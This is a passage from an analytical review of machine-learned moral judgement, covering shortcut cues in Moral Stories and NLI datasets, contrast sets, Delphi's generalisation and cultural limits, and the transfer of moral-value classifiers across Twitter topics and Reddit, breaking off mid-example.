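Suppose training gives "cigarette" a weight of 1.2, "lit" 0.3, "got" 0.1, "left" 0.4, and every other word zero. These numbers are invented, but "left" could easily get a positive weight in a dataset where narrators leave children in cars or leave restaurants without paying. The two versions then score as follows.

| | Getting into the taxi | Leaving the taxi |
|---|---|---|
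| Score *s* | 0.3 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.6 | 0.3 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| Word-based rule | 83% "wrong" | 87% "wrong" |
| Moral reading | Wrong: the driver has to breathe the smoke | Acceptable: the narrator is on the way out |

The word-based rule labels the first version correctly and the second incorrectly, with slightly higher confidence on the second. It fails because the morally important fact is where the smoke goes, and the text describes this with words that appear in all kinds of scenarios.

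A classifier that never changes its verdict gets exactly one of the two versions right in every pair like this. If it was right about all the originals, its accuracy on the edited versions will be zero. Chance-level accuracy on the edited versions is therefore poor evidence that a classifier ignored the edits. A classifier that was right about all the originals and scores 50% on the edited versions changed its verdict for half the pairs.

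### Fitzgerald's edits to Moral Stories

That point matters for the contrast set that Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, made from the first 333 rows of Moral Stories. Fitzgerald used it to test a RoBERTa classifier that had near-perfect accuracy on the original data. One of the four groups of edits swapped names and genders, a cue that other research studies separately. The table covers the other three groups and divides slanted wording into two kinds.

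| Edit | Should the label change? | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original test set) | – | 2,000 | 99.6% |
| Misleading norm | No | 180 | 98.3% |
| Wording that states a verdict | No | 227 | 77.1% |
| Wording that implies a verdict | No | 101 | 59.4% |
| Changed facts | Yes | 188 | 51.6% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for two of these, 99.8% for the original stories and 98.8% for misleading norms.

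The classifier's score fell to 51.6% when Fitzgerald changed a few words so that the right verdict would be different, for example by turning the cigarettes that a child gives to classmates into candy cigarettes. Since the classifier had judged nearly all the original stories correctly, this suggests that it changed its verdict on about half of the edited ones. It did worst when only an object changed, getting 6 of 23 items right, but 23 items are too few to say much about objects in general.

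The classifier was the version given the full input, including the consequence. For this version, the tone of the consequence is nearly enough to solve the task, and Fitzgerald's edits often left that tone unchanged. In one story, George calls an ambulance for a minor cut from a nail, and the crew is annoyed. The edited version makes the nail rusty and changes the label to "moral", but the crew is still annoyed. In another, a judge at an acting competition warmly congratulates the winners. The edited version, labelled "immoral", makes him a judge at a murder trial who congratulates the witnesses, but in the consequence the winners of the competition still feel comforted.

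A classifier that judges by the outcome would get both of these wrong. The result is good evidence that relying on the consequence causes errors when outcomes no longer match labels. It is weaker evidence that classifiers fail to understand situations, because a classifier that wasn't given the consequence might have done better or worse on the same edits.

Some of the new labels are also doubtful. A rusty nail is a reason to see a doctor about tetanus, but hardly to call an ambulance. Fitzgerald made the edits alone, and the paper does not report that anyone else checked the labels. Some edits changed much more than a few words. In one original item, a woman with a week off work spends a few restful days at the beach. In the edited version, she leaves her newborn in its crib while she is there and returns to find it dead. With 188 items, sampling error alone allows a true accuracy from about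 44% to 59%.

The edits to wording test the opposite failing, in which a classifier changes its verdict when it should not. Fitzgerald inserted a judgement into the description, as in "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space". The classifier stuck to the original label in 77% of such cases. In the other 23% a few words of praise or blame were apparently enough to change the outcome. (Some features inside recent language models also follow the word "morally" itself, as *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found.)

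The lower score for implied verdicts is harder to interpret because these edits often add facts. In one example, Pauline tells Kathy that her cookies taste terrible and spits out a bite. The edited version adds that she does so "out of a desire to help her friend", which is a legitimate reason to judge her less harshly. Fitzgerald accepts that even a human might label some of the slanted versions differently.

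Misleading norms hardly affected the classifier. Fitzgerald suggests that it learned the norms in training and no longer needs them, much as adults need no reminder that stealing is wrong. A simpler explanation is that the classifier relies on the consequence, which these edits left unchanged, and so would keep its original verdict whatever norm it was given. Keeping that verdict may not even be correct, since Emelin and colleagues defined the label relative to the norm when the classifier is given one.

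Thomas and colleagues' contrast set avoids some of these problems. It has 200 pairs, each checked by three members of the team. Half of the edits change the label and half preserve it, so a model that ignored every edit would score at most about 50% on the edited versions. The researchers tested four prompted models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Under the prompts that held up best, accuracy was usually between 2 and 5 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. Choosing the best of ten prompts after seeing the results makes the models look somewhat better than they are, but the drops would not be this small if the models generally ignored the edits. The comparison with Fitzgerald's result is loose because the datasets, edits and models all differ.

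### Looking for cues in the data

A contrast set tests only the changes that its author thinks of. Training a classifier on only part of the input, which should not be enough to determine the label, can reveal cues in the dataset itself. Researchers developed this partial-input baseline for natural language inference, where a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the answer, but *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) recounts that classifiers trained only on hypotheses beat chance on several datasets.

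Classifiers can use surface cues in natural language inference (NLI) because of how people wrote the hypotheses. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" had the label "contradiction". This is probably because denying the premise is the easiest way to contradict it. Given a boy in a pool, a worker writes that nobody is in a pool. Vague phrases such as "a human" or "is outside" are associated with the label "entailment", since a worker can write a true statement by making the premise less specific.

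A successful partial-input baseline proves that a cue is available, but not that a classifier with the full input relies on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took items that the partial-input classifier had labelled correctly and edited the premise so that the right label changed. Full-input models often predicted the new label despite the cue. The 2023 study extended the test to more tasks and datasets and concluded that full-input models may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

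In Moral Stories, the run on the action alone is a partial-input baseline, because the label is supposed to depend on the norm. Its 84% score is harder to interpret than a similar score would be in natural language inference. A reader cannot tell from a hypothesis alone whether it follows from a missing premise, but many actions are plainly right or wrong whatever norm comes with them. In another story, for example, an interrogator orders that a suspect be waterboarded, and most readers could label that action without further information.

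Simple features offer a second method. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, trained logistic regression on single words and word pairs from 19 benchmarks for language models. Such a classifier is too simple to have the abilities that the benchmarks are meant to test, so any success must come from surface patterns. The researchers measured success with Cohen's kappa,

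κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the share of correct answers and P_e is the share that guessing would give. With two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.2 corresponds to 60% correct. On nine of the 19 benchmarks, the best set of features exceeded 0.2.

One of the 19 was Moral Permissibility, a two-choice task with 338 items from the BIG-Bench collection. In the validation stage, measures of readability and vocabulary predicted its answers best. One such measure is the Flesch reading-ease score, which is based on the length of sentences and words. Individual words predicted the answers less well. If this result holds up, the cue in that task is style, which a list of suspicious words would miss. But the researchers had to divide the 338 items among training, validation and testing, so chance may well have decided which of the 13 sets of features came first.

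Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that some families of language models did better on items that the simple classifiers had solved. They call this evidence inconclusive because those items may just be easier.

Researchers can also try to keep cues out of a dataset while collecting it. Lourie and colleagues chose real anecdotes for Scruples partly because crowdsourced texts often contain annotation artefacts. However, people edit forum posts after reading the replies, and an added line apologising to a sister, for example, gives away the verdict. The researchers therefore recovered each post's original text from a copy that a bot had saved in the comments, and discarded posts for which they found no copy.

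### From a cue in the data to a cue in use

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines the search for cues with a test of whether a given classifier uses them. First, a language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains *no*, *not* or *never*". Each pattern is written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The method then keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. For the inference dataset MNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to ten.

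The second stage tests the trained classifier. For each pattern, GPT-4o rewrites texts so that the pattern disappears while the correct label stays the same, and a different model checks the result. The program measures

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where "label" is the one that the pattern goes with. If the probability falls by more than three points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier uses the pattern.

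By this test, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Both relied on negation and on words shared between premise and hypothesis, but three patterns associated with contradiction affected only BERT. Models trained on the same dataset can therefore learn different shortcuts, so we cannot tell from a list of cues in the data which ones a given classifier has learned.

The pattern most strongly tied to a label has "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, yet it failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as proof that models don't necessarily use a cue that is strongly associated with a label. That is true in general, but this example is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than for some patterns that passed. The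 pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect a real effect.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to two tasks that did not involve moral data, but their results suggest what might happen with moral data. In film reviews, words such as "stupid" and "worst" were strongly associated with negative labels, but none of the patterns tested passed the test for whether the classifier used them. When a review was rewritten to express the same opinion in other words, the classifier gave nearly the same answer.

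All ten patterns passed on online comments labelled for toxicity. Removing religious keywords lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points, which is troubling because mentioning a religion is not an offence. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" caused the largest fall, 67 points, but that fall may be justified because insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic.

Moral datasets contain both words that act as shortcuts and words that may carry moral content. A classifier that reacts to "cigarette" regardless of who breathes the smoke has learned a shortcut, but reacting to "stole" may reflect something learned about theft. UNMASK can establish that a classifier depends on a word, but people still have to decide whether it should. The method also needs cues that a short program can detect, so it would probably miss the outcome shortcut in Moral Stories, where a happy ending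 can be worded in many ways. Emelin and colleagues found that shortcut more simply, by comparing classifiers that were given the outcome with classifiers that were not.

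## Do judgements learned on one set of everyday situations carry over to others?

Learned judgements carry over fairly well to new combinations of familiar elements, as long as the people judging resemble those who supplied the training labels. The evidence for transfer to other datasets is weaker, because most of it comes from models that were trained further on the new task.

Delphi, a model with 11 billion parameters, is a well-documented case. In *Delphi*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) took Unicorn, a version of Google's language model T5-11B already trained on six benchmarks of everyday common sense, and trained it further on the 1.7 million judgements in the Norm Bank. The resulting model labels an action as good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual) and gives a short written verdict such as "it's rude".

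### What the 92.8% measures

Delphi's score of 92.8% on held-out examples is an average of two figures. Jiang and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples and asked three crowdworkers whether Delphi's written verdict on each one was plausible. The majority accepted 91.2% of its verdicts on described situations and 94.3% of its answers to general statements, such as "it's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend".

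Jiang and colleagues also report that Delphi's labels for described situations match the original labels 80.4% of the time when all three labels count separately, and 93.5% when "good" and "discretionary" count as one. About two thirds of the disagreements are therefore over whether an act is good or merely permissible. Always choosing the more common of the two merged labels would give 66.1% agreement.

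A smaller model trained on 0.1% of the Norm Bank, or roughly 1,400 examples, reached 86.9%. With all the training data it reached 93.2%, so well over a million more examples added about six points. Either the model had already learned much of what it needed in pretraining, or the held-out examples are quite easy to predict once a model has seen a few similar ones.

Prompted models did worse than Delphi on the same bank. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that general training does not fully teach a model to predict human moral judgements. They may be right, but Delphi had also learned how these particular crowdworkers use the labels. GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included 30 examples, but the two runs were also scored differently. The examples can show the model what kind of answer is wanted, though 30 are too few to teach it much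 about morality.

### Situations built up clause by clause

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi beyond the Norm Bank on 259 situations, which they wrote by taking simple actions and adding or changing the context. For example, ignoring a phone call is rude, but ignoring one from a friend during working hours is acceptable. The test measures zero-shot transfer because Delphi had no further training for it.

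Delphi judged 88.7% of the 259 situations correctly. Its reported lead of 16.1 points is over GPT-3 with 30 examples in its prompt. GPT-3 did better with three examples, scoring 75.4%, which reduces the lead to 13.3 points. Sampling error alone could shift Delphi's score by about four points either way, so it may have done almost as well here as on the held-out examples.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how Delphi's verdict changed when they added context to a simple action. The verdict always moved in the same direction as people's judgements, and in 74.5% of cases by the same amount. A model can move in the right direction and still give the wrong label, for example by going from "bad" to "discretionary" when people go from "bad" to "good".

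Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It also classifies exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong. The researchers see such results as evidence that Delphi generalises compositionally, meaning that it judges a new situation by how its parts combine.

However, a rule can get all four cases right by adding up scores, without relating the purpose to the act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "killing a bear" scores −1, "exploding a nuclear bomb" −5, "to save a child" +1.5 and "to please a child" +0.5, and that any total below zero counts as wrong. This gives the correct verdict in each case.

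Some of the published examples are harder to explain in this way. Delphi gave these verdicts on feeding:

| | With hand | Using forks |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding your cat | Normal (discretionary) | Wrong (bad) |
| Feeding your kid | OK (discretionary) | Good (good) |

If Delphi only added up fixed scores for separate phrases, "using forks" would need a lower score than "with hand" to produce the verdicts on the cat, but a higher one to produce the verdicts on the child. Both can't be true, so Delphi must be responding to the combination of phrases. It may have learned from the Norm Bank that children should use cutlery, but even that goes beyond adding up good and bad words.

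To test what kind of training helps, the researchers picked out the simplest situations in the Norm Bank, those without words such as "when", "for" or "but" that usually introduce context. A model trained on these situations, which make up about 7% of the training data, scored 87.1%. A model trained on a random 1% of the data, with and without context, scored 89.7%. The second model did better with about a seventh as much data because some of its data included context. However, both models were tested on the Norm Bank's own test set, where most situations probably have context too, so the second model's training data was also more like the test.

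Outside the 259 situations, Delphi made mistakes that suggest it still relies on surface cues. Jiang and colleagues found that it accepted practising drums at 12:00 and 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30. It condemned killing a bear or a cute bear, but not an ugly bear. It said that torturing a cat in secret was cruel, but accepted it "if others don't see it". It also said that performing genocide was wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs".

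The researchers attribute the last kind of error to harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions. Creating jobs is nearly always good in ordinary text, and the phrase outweighed genocide in Delphi's judgement. This resembles the additive rule and suggests that Delphi combines the parts of a situation properly in some cases but only adds them up in others. The perfect result for direction on the 259 situations is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. The people who built Delphi also wrote those situations, and none of the published examples pairs an atrocity with a beneficial side effect.

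### Harder questions

Jiang and colleagues built a harder test from questions that visitors had typed into Delphi's public website. They chose morally charged topics that were difficult for Delphi, and had five people judge each question. Because the selection depended partly on Delphi's mistakes, its accuracy on this set would understate its accuracy on visitors' questions in general. The ETHICS Hard Test understates accuracy on ordinary items for the same reason.

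They used this set to test a hybrid system that doesn't trust Delphi's first answer. The system works in four steps:

1. It splits a situation into its parts and rewords it in several ways.
2. It collects Delphi's verdicts on all of these, along with verdicts from hand-written rules such as "do not kill".
3. It looks for verdicts that contradict each other, and drops as few as it can to make the rest consistent.
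4. It takes a majority vote among the verdicts that remain.

Delphi alone answered "neutral" to "mass genocide for greater good", while the hybrid answered "negative". The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on the difficult questions but 2.0% lower on a sample from the Norm Bank. Testing only on the familiar Norm Bank data would therefore have favoured Delphi alone.

### Transfer after further training

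Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on ETHICS only after fine-tuning it on examples from that benchmark. This shows a weaker kind of transfer than zero-shot testing would, because it can show that earlier training helps a model learn a new task, but not that the model's existing judgements would match the labels in the new data.

They ran the same procedure on T5-11B and Unicorn, which helps isolate the effect of the Norm Bank. T5-11B had no special training in common sense or morality, Unicorn was trained on the common-sense benchmarks, and Delphi had both kinds of training. The table gives their scores in per cent. For ETHICS, the Test score is before the slash and the Hard Test score is after it. "Full" means that the researchers did not limit training to 100 examples.

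| Tested on | Further training | T5-11B | Unicorn | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, commonsense | 100 examples | 69.9 / 55.4 | 72.8 / 57.9 | 81.0 / 69.0 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | Full | 94.7 / 72.3 | – | 95.2 / 74.6 |
| ETHICS, justice | 100 examples | 33.9 / 21.1 | 47.6 / 36.3 | 55.6 / 43.3 |
| ETHICS, justice | Full | 83.7 / 64.7 | – | 85.1 / 69.4 |
| ETHICS, deontology | 100 examples | 16.9 / 11.0 | 24.7 / 17.5 | 49.6 / 31.0 |
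| ETHICS, deontology | Full | 85.4 / 67.5 | – | 84.9 / 67.1 |
| ETHICS, virtue | 100 examples | 1.6 / 0.8 | 20.1 / 14.2 | 29.5 / 18.2 |
| ETHICS, virtue | Full | 78.6 / 62.3 | – | 81.6 / 66.7 |
| ETHICS, utilitarianism | 100 examples | 82.8 / 70.4 | 80.3 / 70.2 | 84.9 / 76.0 |
| ETHICS, utilitarianism | Full | 88.1 / 78.7 | – | 88.3 / 80.5 |
| Dynahate, round 1 (F1) | 100 examples from round 1 | 86.7 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
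| Dynahate, rounds 2–4 (F1) | 100 examples from round 1 | 56.1 | 62.3 | 67.6 |
| Latent Hatred | 100 examples from Latent Hatred | 67.1 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
| Latent Hatred | 100 examples from Dynahate | 68.0 | 68.5 | 69.4 |

With 100 examples, Delphi does best on every part of ETHICS. The 2025 paper reports improvements of 2.5% to 100.9% over the better of the two other models, but these figures are relative. The largest is on deontology, where the score doubles from 24.7 to 49.6. Because deontology is scored in groups of four items, these scores correspond to about 70% and 84% of single items answered correctly, which is still a large improvement.

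Some of Delphi's lead over T5-11B has little to do with morality. On justice, the common-sense training alone raises the score by almost 14 points, and the Norm Bank adds another eight. T5-11B's 1.6% on virtue is below the 8.2% expected from guessing. A model that answered "does not fit" for every trait would get every group wrong, so T5-11B had probably not yet learned the task. Delphi may have had an advantage simply because it had already been trained to answer short questions about conduct.

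With full training, most of Delphi's lead disappears. On the normal Test, it is ahead of T5-11B by three points at most and slightly behind on deontology. On the Hard Test, it keeps a lead of about two to five points on everything except deontology. The Norm Bank therefore saves a lot of labelling, but adds little for someone who already has thousands of examples of the new task. The Norm Bank also does little to close the gap between the two tests. Even after training on 1.7 million judgements and the benchmark's own training data, Delphi falls from 95.2% on the normal Test to 74.6% on the Hard Test for commonsense morality.

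Delphi's training data, the Norm Bank, also overlaps with ETHICS. It contains the short commonsense scenarios, and the long ones share a source with much of Social Chemistry, so the commonsense rows only partly test transfer. The other four parts of ETHICS are not in the Norm Bank, but their labels again come from English-speaking crowdworkers.

The hate-speech results come closer to testing a model on data unlike its training data. People wrote the Dynahate dataset in four rounds of increasing difficulty, with the first round designed to fool an existing classifier. Latent Hatred consists of tweets from hate groups and their followers, and many of the tweets express prejudice indirectly. The Dynahate rows show F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms.

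All three models do about equally well on the first round of Dynahate, from which their 100 training examples came. On the later rounds, T5-11B loses about 31 points and Delphi about 19. The first-round scores give no reason to prefer Delphi, even though it does much better on harder material. Delphi's smaller drop is one of the clearest signs that what a model learns from moral judgements can help with unfamiliar texts.

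Delphi's advantage nearly disappears when the models are tested on the other dataset. After training on Dynahate, Delphi beats Unicorn on Latent Hatred by 0.9 points, or about nine of the 1,015 test posts. The Norm Bank also includes Social Bias Frames, so Delphi had already learned from thousands of offensive posts. Deciding whether a post is hateful is a narrower task than deciding whether somebody acted wrongly, so we can't learn much from this result about moral verdicts in general.

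### Whose judgements carry over?

In the comparisons so far, the situations differ much more than the people judging them. This matters for an objection that Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) raise in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They argue that however well a model learns to predict its annotators' judgements, it can only mimic the specific population that supplied them, at the time they were supplied.

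This objection is compatible with the results on composed situations, because a model that correctly predicts what American crowdworkers would say about a new situation has generalised while still mimicking them. Delphi's successes are under covariate shift, where p(x) changes, whereas the objection is about concept shift, which involves p(y | x).

The few examples from other cultures fit the objection. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi rates greeting somebody with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but wrongly rates it as acceptable in Qatar. Delphi also rates eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it offensive. More Americans know how the French greet each other than know about table manners in Sri Lanka, so Delphi's verdicts look like those of a reasonably well-informed American. A handful of examples can't settle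 the matter, but the researchers accept that Delphi's awareness of other cultures is limited.

Talat and colleagues also question whether the training situations are representative. The model needs a fair sample of all situations that call for moral judgement, and they doubt anyone could specify what it would contain. AITA supplies all or much of the material for three of the five source datasets. People post there about quarrels in which they think they might be at fault, so the forum probably contains few cases where the answer is obvious to everyone or where the poster would be ashamed to ask.

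The objection is right about the Norm Bank, but it would apply to almost any dataset, and a model can work outside its sample. The composed situations are useful because they test whether it does. They would be more useful if somebody other than the developers had chosen them.

A related complaint is that many of the judgements are not moral. Delphi labels drinking soy milk as bad if you are allergic to soy, which is sensible health advice. It labels cleaning a toilet with a national flag as indefensible, which is closer to a political position. Jiang and colleagues included such cases deliberately, citing moral psychology research that finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions.

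Even so, the choice affects what the 88.7% means. The published examples of composed situations include mixing bleach with ammonia, wearing pyjamas to a party and drinking milk when lactose intolerant. Judging these correctly depends on knowing about chemicals, dress codes and digestion. A model could do well on them and badly on promises or betrayal, and a single accuracy figure would not show the difference.

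Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose differently when they faced a moral dilemma in virtual reality rather than on paper. A classifier that matches people's verdicts on short texts may therefore be poor at predicting what the same people would think in the situations described.

Talat and colleagues go further and argue that a system that outputs moral judgements cannot avoid reinforcing norms, whatever its makers intend. Jiang and colleagues reply that an opinion survey can report what most people believe without endorsing it. The reply seems fair for a research tool, though Delphi gives verdicts such as "It's wrong", whereas a survey would report that most respondents thought so. The dispute is about how people should use the predictions and has little bearing on their accuracy.

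### Looking for principles behind the verdicts

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) argue in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* that if Delphi can judge situations outside its training data, it must have learned some general principles. To identify them, they used Delphi's public website to test it with standard psychological questionnaires. They expected its answers to reflect the outlook of young, English-speaking North Americans, because such people probably supplied most of its labels.

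One of the questionnaires measures how far people think right and wrong depend on autonomy, community and divinity. People normally answer on a seven-point scale, but Delphi has only three labels. The researchers therefore turned each item into ten prompts, such as "An action that is socially acceptable can never be wrong", and counted how often Delphi's answers supported the item. Delphi's answers supported autonomy most, then divinity, then community. This partly fits what the researchers expected from earlier findings that younger Americans rely mainly on autonomy. On a second questionnaire, based on moral foundations, Delphi scored highest on care and fairness.

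A third one measures two sides of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good. Delphi agreed with every item about giving equal weight to everyone's welfare, but with no item about harming some people for the greater good. Its developers had earlier found that Delphi judged running over one person to save four better than running over four to save one. That seemed to suggest it accepted such harm, but as Fraser and colleagues point out, somebody who thinks both acts are wrong could have the same preference.

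These results are consistent with mimicry of the annotators, but they don't establish it. Nobody gave the questionnaires to the people who labelled the Norm Bank, so Fraser and colleagues had to rely on what is known about Mechanical Turk workers in general, who tend to be younger and more liberal than the US population. Many other groups would also value care and fairness and object to sacrificing people.

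It is also unclear whether Delphi's answers reflect principles at all. It agreed with every concrete statement in the moral foundations questionnaire and rejected almost every direct negation, so the researchers could not rank the foundations. They then added milder opposites, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history", and measured how consistently Delphi rejected them. But Delphi also agreed with almost any positive statement containing "sometimes", apparently because it treated "sometimes" as compatible with "always". Its ranking of the foundations may therefore depend partly on how it handles words like "rarely" and "sometimes".

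## Do classifiers of moral values transfer between topics and platforms?

Classifiers of moral values, unlike Delphi or the ETHICS models, only label the moral concern that a text expresses. For example, annotators gave the label "authority" to an #AllLivesMatter tweet that urged parents to teach their children to obey the law. Readers could accept that label whether they agreed with the tweet or found it offensive. A text can express several concerns, or none.

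Classifiers of moral values transfer fairly well between some topics on Twitter but often badly between platforms, even though the five moral foundations are the same whatever people are discussing. How poor the transfer looks also depends on the performance measure.

Most studies report an F1 score, which combines two figures. Precision (P) is the share of flagged texts that really have the label, and recall (R) is the share of texts with the label that the classifier flags. The formula is

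F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

so the score is low if either figure is low. With several labels, macro-F1 counts every label equally and micro-F1 gives more weight to frequent ones. The most frequent label is usually "non-moral", so a classifier can have a respectable micro-F1 while missing most of the moral content.

### Seven topics on Twitter

Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, treated the seven topics of the Twitter corpus as separate domains: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, hate speech, the 2016 US election, #MeToo and Hurricane Sandy. They used each topic in turn as the new domain and the other six as the old ones. They trained BERT in four ways and tested every model on both the old topics and the new one. The table gives the micro-F1/macro-F1 scores, averaged over the seven rounds.

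| Training | Tested on the old topics | Tested on the new topic |
|---|---|---|
| Six old topics | 73.4 / 66.1 | 64.8 / 45.1 |
| New topic only | 53.3 / 30.7 | 73.1 / 46.7 |
| Old topics, then the new one | 66.2 / 54.9 | 74.2 / 54.2 |
| All seven together | 73.3 / 66.2 | 73.5 / 53.3 |
| No training, always "non-moral" | 45.9 / 5.9 | 46.0 / 5.6 |

A model trained without the new topic scored about 8 points lower in micro-F1 than one trained on it, but less than 2 points lower in macro-F1. So for the rarer labels, many tweets about other topics were almost as useful as a smaller number about the new one. Transfer from one topic to six was much weaker, scoring 53.3, compared with 45.9 for a baseline that always answered "non-moral".

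Scores varied widely between topics. When trained on the other six topics, the model reached a macro-F1 of 75.3 on Black Lives Matter but only 38.6 on Hurricane Sandy. On the Baltimore protests and hate speech, its micro-F1 was lower than that of a baseline that always answers "non-moral". These two topics have very few examples of some labels. Only four of the hate-speech tweets express fairness and five express purity, so macro-F1 is not very informative for that topic.

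A small amount of labelled data from the new topic helped a lot. When the researchers trained BERT on the six old topics and then on 10% of the new topic's data, it did about as well on the new topic as a model trained only on 90% of that topic's data.

However, this extra training made the model worse on the old topics, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Training on the usual 90% of the new topic lowered macro-F1 on the old ones from 66.1 to 54.9 on average, and to 41.9 when the new topic was hate speech. Training on only 10% lowered it by 7 points on average. Training on all seven topics together avoided the problem, so forgetting matters mainly to people who have a trained model but not its training data.

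Liscio and colleagues also compared the models' errors with the labels of individual annotators. When a model trained on six topics mislabelled a text from the seventh, at least one annotator had chosen the same label about 60% of the time. They call such errors "not severe", which seems fair for a subjective task. But for models trained on the seventh topic, the figure was about 80%. The share of errors that no annotator had made was therefore about 40% for models that had not been trained on the topic, twice the share for models that had.

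### The words a classifier relies on

A year later, Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023), in *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, looked for the reasons behind these differences. Their method, Tomea, compares the words that two classifiers rely on. It has three steps:

1. For every tweet, a technique called SHAP estimates how much each word raises or lowers the probability of a label, by comparing the output with and without that word.
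2. The program adds up each word's contributions over all the tweets on a topic and converts the totals into standard deviations from the average word.
3. For each label, it takes the *n* words that both topics share and measures how far apart their scores are.

If the lists of scores for topics A and B are i_A and i_B, the distance for one label is

m = ‖i_A − i_B‖ / n

and the overall distance *d* between the topics is the square root of the sum of the ten squared values of *m*, one for each virtue and vice.

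Some words influenced the same label on both sides of a dispute. "Equality" had a strong influence on the fairness label in both All Lives Matter tweets (21.9) and Black Lives Matter tweets (27.7). Other words had much more influence in one topic than in another. "Treason" scored 24.6 for betrayal in Black Lives Matter tweets and 2.6 in All Lives Matter tweets, and "embarrassing" scored 27.2 for degradation in the Baltimore tweets and about zero in the Hurricane Sandy tweets. For subversion, the influential words included "overthrow" and "mayhem" in All Lives Matter tweets but "encourage" and "defiance" in Black Lives Matter tweets.

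These scores partly reflect how often people used a word. Because the program adds up contributions over all the tweets, "treason" could score low on a topic because few people mentioned it there. As a check, the researchers showed crowdworkers the top ten words for three topics and asked which two topics were most alike. The workers' answers correlated with Tomea's distances at 0.4 on average, ranging from 0.74 for fairness to −0.05 for purity.

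The main result is that classifiers transferred worse between topics that were further apart, with a correlation of −0.79 between the distance *d* and macro-F1 on other topics. Part of this correlation probably comes from the hate-speech tweets, which are far from every other topic and on which every transferred model scored between 10 and 13. But the correlation was also negative within five of the seven topics, ranging from −0.54 to −1.0. It was positive for Baltimore and hate speech.

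However, Liscio and colleagues trained each of these models on the other six topics before the seventh and then tested it on those six, so the test topics were already familiar. A model trained last on Hurricane Sandy scored 88.0 on Black Lives Matter, compared with 75.3 in the earlier study for a model with no training on that topic. Tomea's correlation may therefore reflect what a classifier forgets as much as how well it handles new topics.

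### From Twitter to Reddit and back

When the platform changes, the labelling convention usually changes too, which makes a drop in score harder to interpret. In *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT and the smaller DistilBERT on either the Twitter corpus or the Reddit corpus and tested them on both. They used five labels that the two corpora share: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and non-moral.

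Measured by micro-F1, transfer seemed to work much better from Reddit to Twitter than from Twitter to Reddit. DistilBERT trained on Twitter scored 77.2 on Twitter and 62.3 on Reddit, a loss of 14.9 points. When trained on Reddit, it scored 68.7 on Reddit and 67.2 on Twitter, a loss of 1.5 points. BERT's results were nearly the same.

This comparison is misleading because the two models start from different scores on their own platforms. It is better to compare them on the same test data. On Reddit, the Twitter-trained model scored 6.4 points below the Reddit-trained one (62.3 against 68.7). On Twitter, the Reddit-trained model scored 10 points below the Twitter-trained one (67.2 against 77.2). By this measure, transfer was worse from Reddit to Twitter.

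The results for single labels look very different. The table gives DistilBERT's precision before the slash and its recall after it, in per cent.

| Label | Twitter to Twitter | Twitter to Reddit | Reddit to Reddit | Reddit to Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 62 / 54 | 79 / 4 | 57 / 53 | 45 / 38 |
| Fairness | 65 / 62 | 55 / 5 | 54 / 46 | 44 / 27 |
| Loyalty | 59 / 53 | 50 / 3 | 50 / 34 | 62 / 29 |
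| Authority | 53 / 38 | 43 / 1 | 42 / 34 | 45 / 21 |
| Non-moral | 88 / 87 | 65 / 98 | 82 / 80 | 76 / 84 |

The Reddit-trained model lost part of its recall on Twitter, while the Twitter-trained model lost nearly all of its recall on Reddit. The Twitter-trained model found 4% of the Reddit comments that express care and between 1% and 2% of those that express authority, although its precision for care rose.

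To see how both can happen, suppose that 100 of 1,000 Reddit comments express care and that the Twitter-trained model sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged as care | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 comments that express care | 4 | 96 |
| 900 other comments | 1 | 899 |

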